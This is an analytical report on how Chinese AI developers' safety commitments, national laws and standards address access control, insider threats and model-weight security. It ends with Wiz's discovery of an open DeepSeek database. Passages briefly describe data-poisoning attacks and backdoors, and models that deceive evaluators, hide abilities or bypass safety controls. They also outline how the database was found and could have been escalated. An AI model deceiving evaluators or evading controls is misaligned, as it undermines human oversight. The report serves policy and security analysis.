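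The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found much the same gap using a different method. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has no safety framework to grade, so the institute's graders quoted the 2025 Framework instead. They compared it with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose security measures include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insider threats. The passages they quoted for comparison were about open-source releases, data poisoning and the encryption of operational data. For thresholds, they quoted the line on "risk baselines".

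The graders treated Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba as having signed the 2025 Framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) also reports that five companies outside the first seventeen signed it. That is some evidence that companies have adopted the revised text as well as the original, but the comparison still holds because the revision did not change the security clauses.

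### Why the Chinese text might leave out weights and staff

The drafters almost certainly knew of the Seoul clause on insider threats, and they included close counterparts to several neighbouring commitments, such as testing models through expert attacks, publicly reporting their limits, and researching risks to society. Singer gave a reason for the missing red lines but not for the missing insider clause, so the explanations below are inference.

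Many signatories publish their weights, which may explain why nobody insisted on the clause but is a poor reason to oppose it. 01.AI, which specialises in open-source models, signed the Seoul Commitments, as did Zhipu, which also publishes weights. The clause does not cover released weights, so an open developer gives up very little by accepting it.

The missing thresholds offer a better explanation. Paragraph III of the Seoul text makes weight security one of the ways to keep a dangerous model below its threshold. Singer suggested that red lines might have looked too restrictive in China when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. If the drafters left out thresholds for that reason, they also lost the main safety argument for guarding weights. Zhang and colleagues say that China's existing measures mostly deal with harmful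 content and security problems rather than catastrophes, which fits this explanation.

This explanation is incomplete because the promise on insiders, which is in the Seoul list of best practices, does not depend on thresholds. A company also has a commercial reason to guard its weights even if it thinks the model is harmless.

Chinese thinking about severe risks has also developed since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern, in a framework from the country's most influential AI standards body, about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for developers (described by Zhang and colleagues). It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add protections and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead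 to limits on further development or release. A Chinese institution was therefore able to publish thresholds in the same month that CnAISDA issued its revision without them.

The drafters' position may also have played a part. They were officials at a ministry think tank who needed seventeen very different companies to sign, so they might have preferred general promises about data and networks and seen rules for a company's own engineers as that company's business. There is no direct evidence for this.

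### Whether the three have published a framework

None of the three firms appears to have published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of companies' published frameworks, has a section for signatories that have not yet produced one. An earlier version listed Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia there. In a version from about December 2025, Nvidia had moved to the published group, but the three Chinese firms had not.

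MiniMax and 01.AI joined at short notice in February 2025, but that is not much of an excuse, because Nvidia and Magic joined on the same day and have both published safety frameworks. Zhipu had nine months before the Paris deadline and missed it.

In a paper that appeared at a conference in June 2026, Zhang and colleagues count eight of the twenty signatories without a framework, including the three Chinese firms and the French developer Mistral.

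Of the three firms, Zhipu (Z.ai) has the most detailed record. In December 2025 Asia Financial reported that the Future of Life Institute had found no public safety framework at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, but an earlier table from the institute lists Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. Z.ai largely settled the matter in its survey response for the July 2026 index, which took in evidence up to 3 June, by choosing the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The word "yet" is part of the questionnaire's wording, so it should not be read as a promise to publish one.

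Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul Commitments. The institute said Z.ai's rating mostly reflected China's regulatory environment rather than leadership by the company.

Some of Z.ai's other survey answers suggest that it has internal rules it does not publish. It reported a written policy of telling a regulator when tests show that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. Z.ai must therefore have some threshold in mind, and under the Seoul Commitments it should have set that threshold out in a public framework. Z.ai also said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and many uncertainties remained. The Seoul text already allows for such changes, since companies may revise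 their approach as the science develops if they explain the revisions in public.

Z.ai also reported that it logs all staff prompts and the models' responses, and keeps the records for at least 30 days. These logs would help catch an employee who misused a model through the normal interface, but they would not show whether someone had copied the weights, which is what the Seoul clause on insiders is mainly about.

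Zhipu has broken its promise to publish a framework, so outsiders have none against which to check how it protects unreleased weights. The company may still be guarding against insider threats, since a company can spend heavily on safeguards without describing them.

There is less evidence about MiniMax and 01.AI because the Future of Life Institute does not grade them. The latest checks on either company, METR's list and the paper by Zhang and colleagues, found no framework.

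## What Chinese law and national standards require on access

The seventeen signatories were already legally required to control access to their systems when they made their commitments. The requirements come from general laws on networks and data, which also apply to businesses such as banks and online shops. In 2025 the authorities added national standards for generative AI, which are more detailed but formally optional. TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, also publishes a non-binding framework of advice on AI.

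### The general law on networks and data

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires every network operator to prevent unauthorised access to its networks and the theft or leaking of its data. A network operator is anyone who owns or runs a network or provides services over one, so the term covers every signatory. Operators must write internal security rules, put someone in charge of network security, encrypt and back up important data, and log what happens on the network, keeping the logs for at least six months. The 2024 Commitments include no similar promise about logs.

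The graded protection scheme (等级保护) determines how strictly an operator must protect a system. It has five levels, based on how much harm would follow if someone damaged the system. The operator proposes a level, and from level 2 upwards it registers the system with the police. At level 3, licensed assessors check the system every year.

The scheme's baseline standard, GB/T 22239 of 2019, contains most of the insider controls that are missing from the Commitments. At level 3 an operator should give administrators only the privileges they need, log the activity of every user, vet new staff and have them sign confidentiality agreements, and close people's accounts when they leave. The controls that apply to a research cluster therefore depend largely on the level the company proposes for it, and the law does not set a level for machines that train AI models.

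An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised fines, which can now reach ten million yuan for the most serious failures, and added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision, but it gives developers no new duty to protect their models.

The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to manage data security from collection to deletion and to train their staff in it. After an incident, they must inform users and report to the authorities, which Commitment IV does not promise.

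The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, require companies to use measures such as encryption, backup, access control and authentication. Providers of generative AI must also secure their training data. Companies that hold certain kinds and quantities of "important data" must check the backgrounds of staff in key posts. Important data is data whose leak could directly endanger national security, the economy or public health.

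None of these laws mentions model weights, but the legal definition of network data covers any electronic data processed or produced through a network, which would include a file of weights. A company that left its unreleased weights unprotected could be breaking the law even if it had kept all the Commitments. This is only a reading of the definition, though, and a regulator might well care more about leaked user records than about a company's loss of its own property.

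### Separating training from the public service

The most specific rule about the machines that hold models is clause 5.5 of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The clause is a single sentence requiring service providers to separate the environment in which they train models from the one used for inference (running a finished model to answer users). Its stated purpose is to avoid data leaks and "improper access" (不当访问).

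The provider may separate training from inference either physically or logically. With physical separation, they run on different servers and share no hardware. With logical separation, they may share machines, but the provider divides the processors and memory between them, puts them on different virtual networks, or uses access control lists to block connections from one to the other.

Outsiders can reach a developer's public service more easily than any other part of its system. If that service shares a network with the research machines, an intruder who takes over a chatbot server may be able to reach the next model. Separating the two prevents this and also keeps engineers who only maintain the chatbot out of the training cluster. Separation goes further than Commitment IV, whose promise to monitor and protect systems covers only "deployment".

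But separating the two environments mainly helps protect models that are not yet in service. A model that answers users needs its weights on the inference machines, so a company that sells access to a closed model still keeps a copy on the more exposed side. Separation also does nothing about people who work in the training environment and can already open the files there. At every release, someone has to move the weights from the training environment to the inference machines, and the standard has no rule on who may do that or who must approve it. Assessors only check that technical measures keep the two environments apart, so a company could pass with many staff accounts on both sides.

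Several other clauses require providers to monitor inputs for attacks, including attempts to steal data, to audit their code and development frameworks, and to test models for backdoors. Providers must also back up their data, models and tools to keep the business running, which guards against losing a model but not against someone copying it.

The detailed staff rules in GB/T 45654 cover annotators, the people who label training data. Providers must train and test them, and must be able to withdraw their authorisation. The same person may not label and review the same task, and assessors check this by examining at least ten task logs and similar records. The rule is meant to keep labelling accurate, but it would also make it harder for one annotator to plant bad examples. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation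 security specification* (2025), has further clauses on annotators' training, the tasks they receive and their management. GB/T 45654 has no equivalent rules for the engineers who handle finished models.

Most of the standard is about content. Its appendix lists 31 risks, from incitement against the state to discrimination, and recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The listed risks include revealing trade secrets through training data or a model's answers, but only other people's trade secrets. This adds a little support for the narrow reading of "business secrets" in Commitment III.

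CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the title of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), although the official English title uses "security" instead of "safety". CSET kept "security" in the heading of clause 5.5 but translated the same Chinese heading in the matching assessment clause as "Model Environment Safety".

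### How optional is a recommended standard?

The T in GB/T stands for "recommended" (推荐), so companies are not formally required to follow GB/T 45654. But the drafters wrote it mainly for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and meant it to support the official filing process for those services. That process is based on binding rules, the July 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, so a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has a strong reason to pass the standard's assessment. The drafters marked some assessment items as optional, but separation of the two environments is not one of them.

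After mentioning the rules on personal information and copyrighted works in training data, CSET's translators doubted that the authorities could enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers and how quickly they release models. The doubt seems less serious for clause 5.5, because separating networks is ordinary engineering and does not delay a release much.

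The standard's scope is a bigger limitation. It applies to services offered to the public, so a laboratory that trained a model only for its own use would fall outside it. For a signatory with a public chatbot, the duty to separate "the model training environment" most naturally applies to the training of the model behind that chatbot. It is unclear whether the duty also covers a cluster used for unrelated work.

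The signatories very likely knew of the rule, because eleven of the seventeen, or sister companies in the same groups, were among the organisations that drafted it. The eleven included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, 01.AI and DeepSeek.

### Access to training data

A second standard, GB/T 45652, took effect on the same day. This standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers the data used to train a model from scratch and to adapt it afterwards. A company can fail the assessment on a clause that uses 应 ("shall") but not on one that uses 宜 ("should").

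Providers must encrypt training data in transit to prevent theft. To pass, they need technical protections such as identity checks, access control, encryption and backups. They must also isolate and label each training batch so that they can trace where its contents came from. In Commitment III, companies promise encryption and access control only for operational data.

The strictest access rules come by reference from GB/T 35273, an older specification on personal information security. Providers must meet its relevant requirements for any personal information in their training data. Staff should be able to reach only the information their job requires, and they need internal approval before copying or downloading it in bulk. These controls amount to least privilege and something close to two-person approval, but they cover only personal information, so neither would stop someone from copying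 a model.

Providers must also get approval and make a log entry before they delete someone's data at that person's request. They must train and test people in key data-processing posts. A dedicated security team with clearly assigned posts and user roles is recommended but not required.

The recommendation that could matter most for insiders is that systems processing training data should meet at least level 3 of the graded protection scheme, which involves annual assessments and controls on every user. The assessment also treats this recommendation as optional, so a company can grade its training platform lower and still comply. If it were mandatory, at least the part of the platform that handles data would have to meet level 3.

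The voluntary promise on data poisoning is stronger than the standard, which states only that companies "should" test for it. The drafters describe two kinds of attack: adding large amounts of mislabelled or irrelevant data to make the model worse overall, and adding examples with a particular feature so that the model errs on certain inputs. The ability to find and remove such data is an optional item in the assessment.

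### The framework that names stolen parameters

In September 2024, three months before the Commitments, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) listed "stealing and tampering" among the risks of AI models. It warned that attackers could steal or alter "core algorithm information, including parameters" (in practice, the weights), which could leak business secrets. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law, useful mainly as groundwork for later rules.

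The advice that follows does not quite match the warning. The technical measures for models aim to make them easier to explain and to develop them securely, with no separate measure against theft. Another measure would protect a running model from tampering. The closest thing to a rule on guarding weights is in the guidelines for developers, under which they should guarantee the security of the training environment, including its network configuration and data encryption.

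TC260 gave customers more precise advice on access than it gave developers. It advised government departments and critical infrastructure operators that use AI to choose strong passwords, turn on multi-factor authentication and limit access to data. It also worried that their employees might type internal documents into a chatbot. For developers' employees, it recommended safety education and training, in a paragraph about ethics. It recognised "unauthorized access" as a cause of data leaks and asked service providers to report security incidents promptly to the authorities.

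Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260 kept the structure, refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called Version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. Defects in a published model can spread to everything others build on it, and criminals can use the model to train malicious ones. These risks arise after a developer publishes its weights, so they are separate from the risk of theft.

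The Indian Express reported in 2026 that the latest edition covers models that acquire system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or bypass safety controls. A developer would need controls on its internal systems to contain such a model, and some of these, such as narrow permissions and good logs, would also help prevent misuse by staff.

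### The rules side by side

| Instrument | Force | Object protected | Staff | Logs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law and graded protection | Binding law; detail in a recommended baseline standard | Networks and the data on them | Responsible person; vetting and closed accounts in the baseline standard | Kept for at least six months | Not named |
| Data Security Law and 2025 Regulations | Binding | Data, including training data | Training; background checks at some holders of important data | No separate rule on access logs | Not named |
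| GB/T 45654 | Recommended, but supports official filing | Public generative AI services | Detailed rules for annotators | Monitoring and annotation records; no access log for models | Not named; training environment kept separate |
| GB/T 45652 | Recommended | Training data | Training for key posts; other roles a "should" | Deletions on request | Not named |
| TC260 framework 1.0 | Guidance | Models, data and systems | General safety education | No access log for developers | "Parameters" named as a target of theft |

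TC260 wrote in 2024 that industry associations should draw up self-regulation conventions that "exceed regulatory requirements". On access, the AIIA's Commitments mostly do not exceed those requirements. The signatories promised access control for operational data, but they already had to prevent unauthorised access to all of their data.

### Whether duties depend on what a model can do

In an October 2026 report, the American research firm SemiAnalysis studied safety disclosures by Chinese developers. According to The Indian Express's summary of the report, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks based on a model's capabilities or to publish such assessments. SemiAnalysis added that the latest TC260 framework also imposes no mandatory duties tied to capability.

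Besides the Interim Measures, XJTLU lists AI-specific regulations on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (which includes deepfakes) and the labelling of AI-generated content. All of these rules deal with services or content that reach the public. GB/T 45654 has the same focus, although the 2024 draft, which CSET also translated, was meant to cover risks from "the software and hardware environment" as well.

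SemiAnalysis's description fits the general laws less well. They require a company to keep logs and prevent unauthorised access even on a research cluster that no customer ever touches, whatever the company does with the results. These binding duties inside a laboratory qualify SemiAnalysis's judgment but don't refute it, because it said "principally" and was mainly concerned with risk assessment.

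Chinese rules on access do not become stricter as models become more capable. A provider must separate training from inference in the same way for a simple customer-service bot as for the most powerful model in the country. The rules instead become stricter with the sensitivity of the data or the importance of the system. Graded protection comes closest to an exception because its levels depend on the harm that damage to a system would cause, so a regulator could in principle demand a high level for a cluster that held a dangerous model. However, no rule tells the operator to consider what a thief could do with the model, which is the basis for the higher security levels that Google DeepMind recommends for its more dangerous models.

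In 2024, the first version of TC260's framework proposed that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, and require protection for them throughout their life cycle, including research and training. If SemiAnalysis is right, that proposal was still only advice two years later.

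## What the companies report about their own controls

In Commitment V, signatories promise to be open about how they manage 安全 and about what their models can and cannot do. Under this commitment, a company could disclose who has access to its systems. But the wording leaves much to each company's discretion, and the Chinese version leaves more than the English.

Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reposted CAICT's announcement of the 2025 Framework with the text in Chinese and English. In the Chinese text, companies promise to "publicly disclose" (公开披露) a model's functions, suitable uses and limits, and to tell the public about its possible risks. For governance measures, they promise only to "proactively disclose" (主动披露), to increase transparency for "all stakeholders". A firm that described its access rules only to a ministry and its largest customers could fairly claim to have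 kept the promise on governance measures. Neither version sets a deadline, a format or a minimum level of detail.

### The July 2025 disclosures

In March 2025, three months after the signing, CAICT began collecting accounts of how signatories were carrying out the 2024 Commitments. CAICT and the AIIA launched a website for these accounts around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in late July. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about the conference, describes the website's contents.

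The site listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and two cybersecurity companies, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. That brought the total to 22, the same number CAICT gave in January 2026. So Moonshot, Baichuan and ModelBest, three of the start-ups missing from the first list, had almost certainly still not joined.

CAICT says that disclosures by eighteen companies yielded 43 "typical practices" under the six headings of the 2024 text. If all eighteen were signatories, four of the 22 had disclosed nothing, and at least thirteen of the original seventeen had taken part, since only five joined later.

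CAICT's examples of what the companies disclosed are the structure of their safety teams, their risk-management plans and their risk baselines (Commitment I), their methods for attacking their own models (Commitment II), and their emergency-response mechanisms (Commitment IV). None concerns encryption or access control for operational data, the clearest promise about access in the text. The site presumably has something on data security, since that was one of the six headings, but CAICT did not highlight it.

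Concordia AI described the disclosures as "relatively generic" brief summaries of common practices, without detailed insight into individual companies. The count of 43 practices fits that description, since it averages fewer than two and a half per company. If each of the 18 companies had reported one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108. Either most companies reported on only a few of their commitments, or CAICT merged similar answers.

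Merging answers makes sense for teaching other companies good practice, but it is much less useful for holding a company to its promises. A merged summary can show that signatories have emergency-response plans, but not whether a particular signatory has one. A useful disclosure about internal access would list which groups of staff can open users' conversations, who approves exceptions, and how long the company keeps the logs. A company could publish this without helping an attacker much.

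CAICT has left the testing of these disclosures for later, so the 43 practices remain the companies' own accounts.

### Are the commitments more than talk?

In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues asked whether the launch of CnAISDA showed a serious national commitment to AI safety or was mostly talk. They criticized the absence of DeepSeek and some other important firms from the 2025 Framework, which they called the second round of commitments. They also said that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them, but added that compliance was patchy worldwide.

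A reader commented under the article that it was highly misleading. The reader said the "second round" was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, and companies had not signed it because it described things still to be done. DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they had implemented the first round, seven months after signing it.

CAICT published the Framework without a list of signatories, so we can infer little about DeepSeek's attitude from its absence. Graders at the Future of Life Institute counted DeepSeek as having signed. The Framework consists of seven promises, most of them carried over from the text DeepSeek had already signed, so "work plan" is the wrong description. It came from CnAISDA, not the AIIA.

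The July disclosures are also a fair objection, since Elmgren and his co-authors did not mention them. Concordia AI thought the content was generic but took the conference release as a sign that CAICT was actively promoting and implementing the commitments. The pledge was voluntary, but it would hardly have led to four months of collecting answers from companies if nobody had intended to follow up on it.

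It is less certain that DeepSeek was among the eighteen. The reader who says it was is anonymous, and neither CAICT's report nor Concordia AI's newsletter names the companies. DeepSeek probably took part, since at least thirteen of the first seventeen did. Even if it did, the merged summaries would not show what it reported about its own servers.

The reply also does not address the criticism about the Seoul Commitments. DeepSeek never signed them, and the three Chinese firms that did still appear not to have published the safety frameworks they promised.

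Outsiders also depend on self-reporting in other countries. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table of how far companies had kept the Seoul pledge, gave Anthropic and xAI the best rating, "substantially implemented", based on their own survey responses. But each company had published a framework under its own name, so a whistleblower or a later incident could prove it wrong on a specific point, which is hard to do with a summary of common practices.

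### The companies that CAICT names

The January 2026 report from CAICT gives examples from individual companies, which makes it more specific than the website as Concordia AI describes it. It does not say whether the examples came from the July disclosures. The table lists the examples closest to security, and two that show what else companies report under the heading 安全.

| Company | What CAICT describes | Main concern |
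|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Code audits and attempted break-ins on its training platform, model interfaces and web administration pages | Unauthorised access to systems |
| Tencent | A scanner that detects 30 kinds of AI software component; monitoring for newly found flaws in such components | Weaknesses in infrastructure |
| China Mobile | An internal guideline on risks in AI infrastructure, in providing services and in using them | Secure and lawful operations |
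| Alibaba | Compliance points for personal information, content, models and intellectual property throughout a product's life | Compliance |
| Ant Group | Software that analyses the intent, mood and topic of conversations with its assistant, Zhixiaobao | Harmful answers |
| China Unicom (not a signatory) | Monitoring of data exports and interfaces; checks for leaks and abuse of permissions | Misuse of data and access |

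iFlytek's example has the most technical detail. Its testers looked for three kinds of flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary input field and the system carries them out. With 越权访问, a person with a limited account manages to do things reserved for someone with more authority. The third kind, unauthorised API calls, occurs when a program answers requests without checking who sent them, as Ollama did by default.

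The second flaw matters most for insider threats, because an employee or contractor already has an account to start from. This kind of audit checks whether the permission system enforces the company's rules. It would not reveal that the rules are too generous, for example because they let two hundred engineers copy any model. CAICT also does not say when the tests took place, how many flaws were found, or whether iFlytek's own staff or an outside firm did the work.

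Tencent's examples are tools, including AI Infra Guard, a scanner from its Zhuque security laboratory that can recognise training frameworks and look for vulnerabilities in them. CAICT lists the monitoring system among commercial products. A company that builds such tools very likely uses them itself, but this is an assumption. CAICT describes what the tools can do and does not report any results from scans of Tencent's own machines.

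China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator that has not signed the Commitments, has the closest thing to an insider control at a named Chinese company. According to CAICT, it monitors data exports and can block risky ones in real time. It also inspects its AI applications at each stage, including training and retirement, for problems such as data leaks and abuse of permissions (权限滥用). Monitoring exports can catch someone with legitimate access, because the alarm depends on what leaves the system rather than who is logged in. The same method would work for model weights, although CAICT describes it only for data.

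Elsewhere in its report, CAICT cites no signatory in its passages on access control and identity verification. Its examples are Knostic, a commercial product that limits what staff can retrieve through an AI assistant; a question-answering system of CAICT's own; OpenAI's identity check for developers; and Scalekit, a company that authenticates AI agents. Both passages concern finished applications, so CAICT may just have wanted well-known products. But it had been collecting practices from signatories for months, and these passages were the obvious place to use any good description of access rules that a signatory had sent.

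In its passage on organisation, CAICT names Microsoft's Aether committee and Office of Responsible AI, and explains which kinds of expert sit in IBM's equivalent office. It gives one sentence to Chinese companies, saying that Tencent, Alibaba and others have also set up bodies to govern AI safety. It doesn't give these bodies' names, membership or powers, so it is unclear whether any of them decides who gets access to a model.

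### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent in their own words

Companies also describe their safeguards outside CAICT's process. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, summarised what three of the best-known signatories had said about theirs.

DeepSeek says it runs safety assessments and red-team tests (attacks by its own testers) throughout model development. It says it also includes safety data in training so that the model learns to behave more safely without depending on filters added afterwards. These measures are meant to shape what a model says, but they don't restrict who can copy it.

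DeepSeek recommends restricting an AI agent's permissions, isolating complex tasks, and requiring a person to approve significant operations. Companies use nearly the same measures against insiders: least privilege, separation, and approval by someone else. DeepSeek evidently understands the reasoning behind them. But the advice concerns software, and is not evidence that DeepSeek's engineers work under similar restrictions or that the company follows it with the agents it uses internally.

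Alibaba makes more general statements about its Qwen models, citing the principles of reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight. Tencent has a safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations. "Operations" could include controls on staff, but Mint's summary of the framework isn't specific enough for an outsider to identify a violation.

Mint stresses that many Chinese safeguards do not depend on voluntary commitments, because the government imposes them. This may help explain why the public statements are so thin, since a company that has already given an assessment to a regulator may see little to gain from publishing one. Z.ai's policy of alerting a regulator to dangerous test results fits this explanation. If companies usually report to regulators rather than the public, officials may know far more about internal controls than the public does. But the binding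 rules mostly cover services and data, so even officials may not have asked about the weights of a model that nobody outside the company uses.

### Statements to investors

A company that exaggerates its security in voluntary statements on its website risks little more than embarrassment, but Hong Kong law makes directors liable to investors for untrue statements in a prospectus. This applies to Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

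Alibaba and Baidu have shares traded in New York and file annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Under rules the Commission adopted in 2023, foreign companies must describe in those reports how they identify and manage material cybersecurity risks, whether they use outside assessors or auditors, and how the board oversees those risks. Commitment V has no such list of required contents. Hong Kong's exchange expects companies with a primary listing there, such as Tencent, to describe their consumer data protection policies and how they implement and monitor them, or to explain why they have not.

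Like the Commitments, these rules emphasise cybersecurity in general and customers' data in particular. They don't specifically require companies to disclose who inside the company can copy an unreleased model. A company might disclose this anyway, since losing its best model could matter a great deal to shareholders. But companies also use investor documents to protect themselves against later complaints. A warning that "unauthorised access may occur" serves that purpose without describing any measures to prevent such access.

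Certificates from outside auditors would be better evidence. The best-known is for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security whose controls include privileged access, logging and confidentiality agreements with staff. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so one for a cloud service may not cover the cluster where researchers train the next model. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the management of AI. CAICT lists it among several international frameworks that call for risk assessment, and says model developers find it hard to put such abstract requirements into practice.

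### How many models came with test results

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, counted what nine Chinese developers had published about each of 857 models they had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, The Indian Express reported. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Seven of them have signed the 2024 Commitments. Moonshot and StepFun are not among the first seventeen signatories or the five that joined later.

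| Result | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result that could be matched to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining thirteen releases presumably had some disclosure that did not meet SemiAnalysis's definition. The firm counted only specific published results for a named model, such as a test of harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), privacy or dangerous abilities. It excluded general claims that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe. Most of the statements from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent in Mint's summary would not count, and neither would a summary of common practices.

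The count covers safety tests, not security. Even the privacy tests in the definition typically check whether a model will reveal personal information in its answers, not whether an employee can open the database where conversations are stored. Whether a developer publishes test results therefore does not show how well it protects its model weights or servers.

The companies could have tested their models privately, as the Indian Express noted, and their commitments allow for this. In Commitment II, signatories promise to test models before release, but they do not promise to publish the results. Commitment V obliges them to disclose a model's limits and possible risks, which a company can do in a paragraph of a user agreement without giving any figures. The 813 releases without published results therefore did not necessarily break either commitment.

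The percentages include nearly four years before the companies signed anything, and the newspaper gave no breakdown by year, so they don't show whether disclosure improved after December 2024. They may also make the companies look worse than they are. Developers often publish one model in many sizes and versions, and if SemiAnalysis counted each separately, a single report on the main version would leave the others without results of their own. The counting method does less to explain why only nine releases had results by launch day, which is a small number for nine large developers over more than five years.

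There is no matching count for American companies, so the review does not establish how far apart the two countries are. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for dangerous abilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Without such tests, outsiders have little basis for judging how heavily a company should guard a model.

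Other organisations can fill part of that gap. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a technical report, to which Concordia AI staff contributed, on tests of 18 leading Chinese and foreign models for warning signs of severe risks. Anyone with enough computing power can run such tests on a model with public weights, but outsiders cannot check a company's staff permissions or access logs without its cooperation.

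## DeepSeek's open database and other exposures at signatories

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained users' chatbot conversations in plain text. Weeks earlier, DeepSeek had signed the 2024 Commitments, in which companies promise to encrypt this kind of data in storage and control access to it.

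### How Wiz found the database

Wiz published its findings on 29 January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a ‘rookie’ cyber error*. DeepSeek had released its R1 model nine days earlier, and the company's sudden fame led the researchers to look at its security from the outside.

Wiz researchers first listed the publicly reachable addresses under deepseek.com and found about thirty. Most hosted expected content, such as the chatbot, a status page and documentation for programmers. Websites normally accept connections through two numbered channels, ports 80 and 443. The researchers also tried other ports and found two unusual ones, 8123 and 9000, open on the hosts dev.deepseek.com and oauth2callback.deepseek.com. Wiz said the search took minutes.

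The ports led to ClickHouse, an open-source database program developed by the Russian company Yandex. Companies use it to quickly search very large collections of data, often logs, which are records of server activity. ClickHouse has a web page where users can type commands in SQL, the standard database language, and DeepSeek's copy accepted commands from any visitor. The researchers listed its tables and found one, called log_stream, with more than a million entries.

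| Column in the table | What Wiz reported in it |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Dates from 6 January 2025 onwards |
| span_name | References to DeepSeek's internal API endpoints, the addresses through which its programs call one another |
| string.values | Plain-text logs with chat history, API keys, backend details and operational metadata |
| _service | The DeepSeek service that had produced the entry |
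| _source | The origin of the request, with chat history, API keys, directory structures and chatbot metadata |

An API key is a password that a program uses to identify itself to a service. Wiz did not say whose keys these were. If they belonged to customers, a thief could have used DeepSeek's models at the customers' expense. If they were DeepSeek's own, they might have given access to other internal systems. The directory structures show where a server keeps its files, which would do little harm alone but would save an intruder time.

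A single exchange with a chatbot can produce several log entries, and other entries may record only technical events, so a million entries does not mean a million conversations. The earliest log date, 6 January, also can't be used to tell how long the database had been open. It may only be the date of the oldest entries DeepSeek had kept, and DeepSeek may have opened the port just the day before Wiz looked.

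### Why control of the database was worse than the leaked logs

Wiz reported that a visitor could run any SQL command on DeepSeek's database and so had full control of it. Read access to the logs alone would have exposed other people's conversations and some working keys. Full control was worse because it also allowed a visitor to change and delete records. An intruder could have erased the entries that DeepSeek's engineers would need to work out what had happened, or planted false ones to mislead them.

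ClickHouse also has a function that reads a file on the server as if it were a table. Wiz gave an example command and warned that an attacker might have used it to copy plain-text passwords, local files and proprietary information. Whether it would have worked depended on DeepSeek's settings, since ClickHouse by default restricts the function to a single folder. If it had worked, an intruder might have found a password that opened a second machine, and a file there that opened a third. Gaining more authority in this way is called privilege escalation, and it is the main route from an open store of logs to something more valuable, such as the weights of an unreleased model.

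The researchers did not try any of this. They said they ran no intrusive queries beyond enumeration (listing what a system contains), although they must have looked at some entries to describe them. So Wiz observed the logs and the open command page, but its warnings about files and escalation are informed guesses. It reported no exposed model weights, training data or source code. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the database server was connected to the machines that train models.

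Wiz sells cloud security and ends its post by offering a product demonstration, so it had a reason to make the discovery sound dramatic. Most of the press coverage relied on its description. The central claim is still credible because Wiz named the hosts and ports, DeepSeek closed the database after hearing from the researchers, and the journalists who covered the story reported no denial.

It is quite plausible that someone else got into the database before Wiz, but nobody has published evidence of this. Wiz used ordinary methods, criminals scan the internet for open databases all the time, and DeepSeek was one of the most closely watched companies in the world that week. DeepSeek could check its records of connections to the server, if it kept any, though a visitor with full control of the database could have altered any records stored in it.

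### What DeepSeek did and said

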